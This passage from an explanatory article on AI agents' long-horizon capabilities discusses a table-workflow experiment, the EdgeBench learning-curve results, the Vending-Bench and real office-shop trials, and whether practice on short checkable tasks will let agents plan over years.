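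In each workflow, the agent uses software tools to filter, sort and change tables. Every step creates another table, so after ten steps the agent sees many tables it doesn't currently need. Nie and colleagues ran the same models again but hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step. The results table shows how many of 20 workflows each model completed. The two larger models had no training on these workflows.

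| Model | Steps | All tables visible | Only the needed tables visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four steps | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four steps | 16 | 0 | 18 |
| 8 billion parameters | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 27 billion parameters | 8 | 19 | 20 |
| 27 billion parameters | 16 | 16 | 20 |

The small model had learned the individual actions well enough for much longer tasks. But with all tables visible, it chose the right action only 50.4% of the time after the fourth step of a sixteen-step workflow, even when the researchers started it from a correct position each time. It had two actions to choose from, so this was no better than chance. With the other tables hidden, it chose correctly 98.3% of the time.

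Hiding the tables that the agent doesn't need for its next step also gives it a hint, because the tables left visible are the ones it should use. Nie and colleagues tested the hint alone by naming the needed tables while leaving everything visible. The model improved but still did worse than when the other tables were hidden, so the hint explains only part of the difference.

Small models still depended on the display after practicing on long tasks. In all three training runs, models trained on sixteen-step workflows with the extra tables hidden completed all 50 test workflows in that format and none with everything visible. In simulated science experiments, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on the shortened display chose better actions with either display. Skill on short tasks seems to carry over to longer ones when each step looks familiar, and larger models tolerate more that is unfamiliar.

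Developers can try to organize the work so that the steps stay familiar. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* suggests that agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams do. One agent could keep the overall plan and give each of the others only the files it needs. This may work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, but the coordinating agent would have to judge what is relevant. In the workflow experiment, the researchers made that judgment for the model.

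### Learning during a twelve-hour run

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests whether agents can learn from experience within a single task. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, large software projects, machine-checked proofs, office work and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. An agent works for at least 12 hours and can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate program that scores it against hidden criteria. In professional tasks, the feedback imitates several rounds of comments from a client.

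The researchers ran five models three times on each task. Progress on a single task was often irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, but the average score followed a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^\beta}.$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the highest score the model would eventually reach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. If $\beta$ is 1 and an agent gets halfway in two hours, it reaches 75% of its maximum after six hours and 90% after eighteen. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of a 12-hour run to within about one point out of 100. The same kind of curve fitted smaller sets of runs that lasted 28 and 72 hours.

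Agents that built on their experience did better than agents that repeatedly started over, and a longer context helped them retain what they had learned. Learning speed doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. So agents are getting better at learning from new results as well as at using what they already know.

EdgeBench uses tasks that give language-model agents rich feedback, because without it they would have to guess how their work would be graded. An agent's score at any moment is its best so far, so a bad experiment wastes time but doesn't lower the score. A subscription firm that measures results yearly can't keep its best year and discard the others, and a 12-hour run would end long before the firm's first result.

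### Running a small shop

Agents that run shops face decisions more like the firm's. In Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first tests, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average. But every model had some runs that failed, for instance because the agent thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. These failures showed no clear link to when the model's context filled up. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished a later version, which covers a full simulated year, with nearly $5,500.

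Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. One of the model's mistakes was offering Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, the model announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better record-keeping tools, losing weeks became rare.

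Current models are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The tests also measure how consistently an agent acts over many decisions more than how well it understands slow effects. For example, someone who finds a snack too expensive walks away the same day, and the agent can lower the price the next day. Customers in the simulation respond to prices according to rules the developers chose. The office shop had real customers, but it was a single shop with no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much its discounts changed later sales.

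### Will practice on checkable tasks be enough?

One view is that agents can learn to plan over years by practising on many tasks that developers can check within hours. Many of the skills needed for long projects are useful in any field, such as dividing up a problem, noticing that an assumption has failed, and finding an easy way to test an idea. People learn similarly. A company director may have seen only a handful of decisions play out over ten years, and otherwise relies on reading, shorter projects and general reasoning.

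Trends give this view some support. Models have become better at designing evaluations, even though no program can score that work. METR also found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, although the task lengths differed widely. In late 2025, the tasks agents could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by sight than when they wrote software. If task lengths in a lagging field also double every 3.6 months, a field that is 100-fold behind will reach software's current level in about two years. A more capable agent also needs less real experience to learn the same thing, because it can choose better surrogates, design better experiments and avoid testing obviously bad ideas.

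The opposing view is that many late effects depend on particular people at a particular time, so an agent can't learn them from any amount of practice elsewhere. Whether the discount loses money depends on how this firm's customers behave and what its competitors do next year. Netflix and Microsoft employ people with long experience of their products but still run experiments to find out what a change does. The same is true of Patel's examples of work that developers can't repeat, such as winning an election.

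On this view, the trend on METR's chart is also weak evidence about such work. According to the METR note, any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, so benchmarks tend to resemble what models have practised. METR's tasks at that time were all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Agents may therefore keep improving rapidly at projects they can test as they go without getting better at predicting the effects of a pension reform.

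General ability helps more when it lets an agent predict a new case more precisely. Suppose the firm will drop the discount once it is 95% sure that the offer loses money, a looser standard than in its earlier experiment. If the true effect is −2 euros and the firm starts with no idea of the size, it needs about 14,600 customers per group. An agent that already predicts −2 euros from general knowledge, with a standard deviation of 4 euros, needs about 13,300. That is 9% fewer customers, but the agent has to wait just as long for the results. If the standard deviation were 1.2 euros, the agent would already be 95% sure and wouldn't need the experiment.

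Practice on checkable tasks could make an agent's long-term predictions more precise when the new case resembles old ones, because a better reasoner learns more from the same records, but it can't help much when the records contain nothing similar. Researchers could find out which situation is more common by asking agents to predict the results of long experiments that are about to end. A trial that began ten years ago and ends next month would test a ten-year prediction in a few weeks, as long as the agent sees only what people knew when the trial began.
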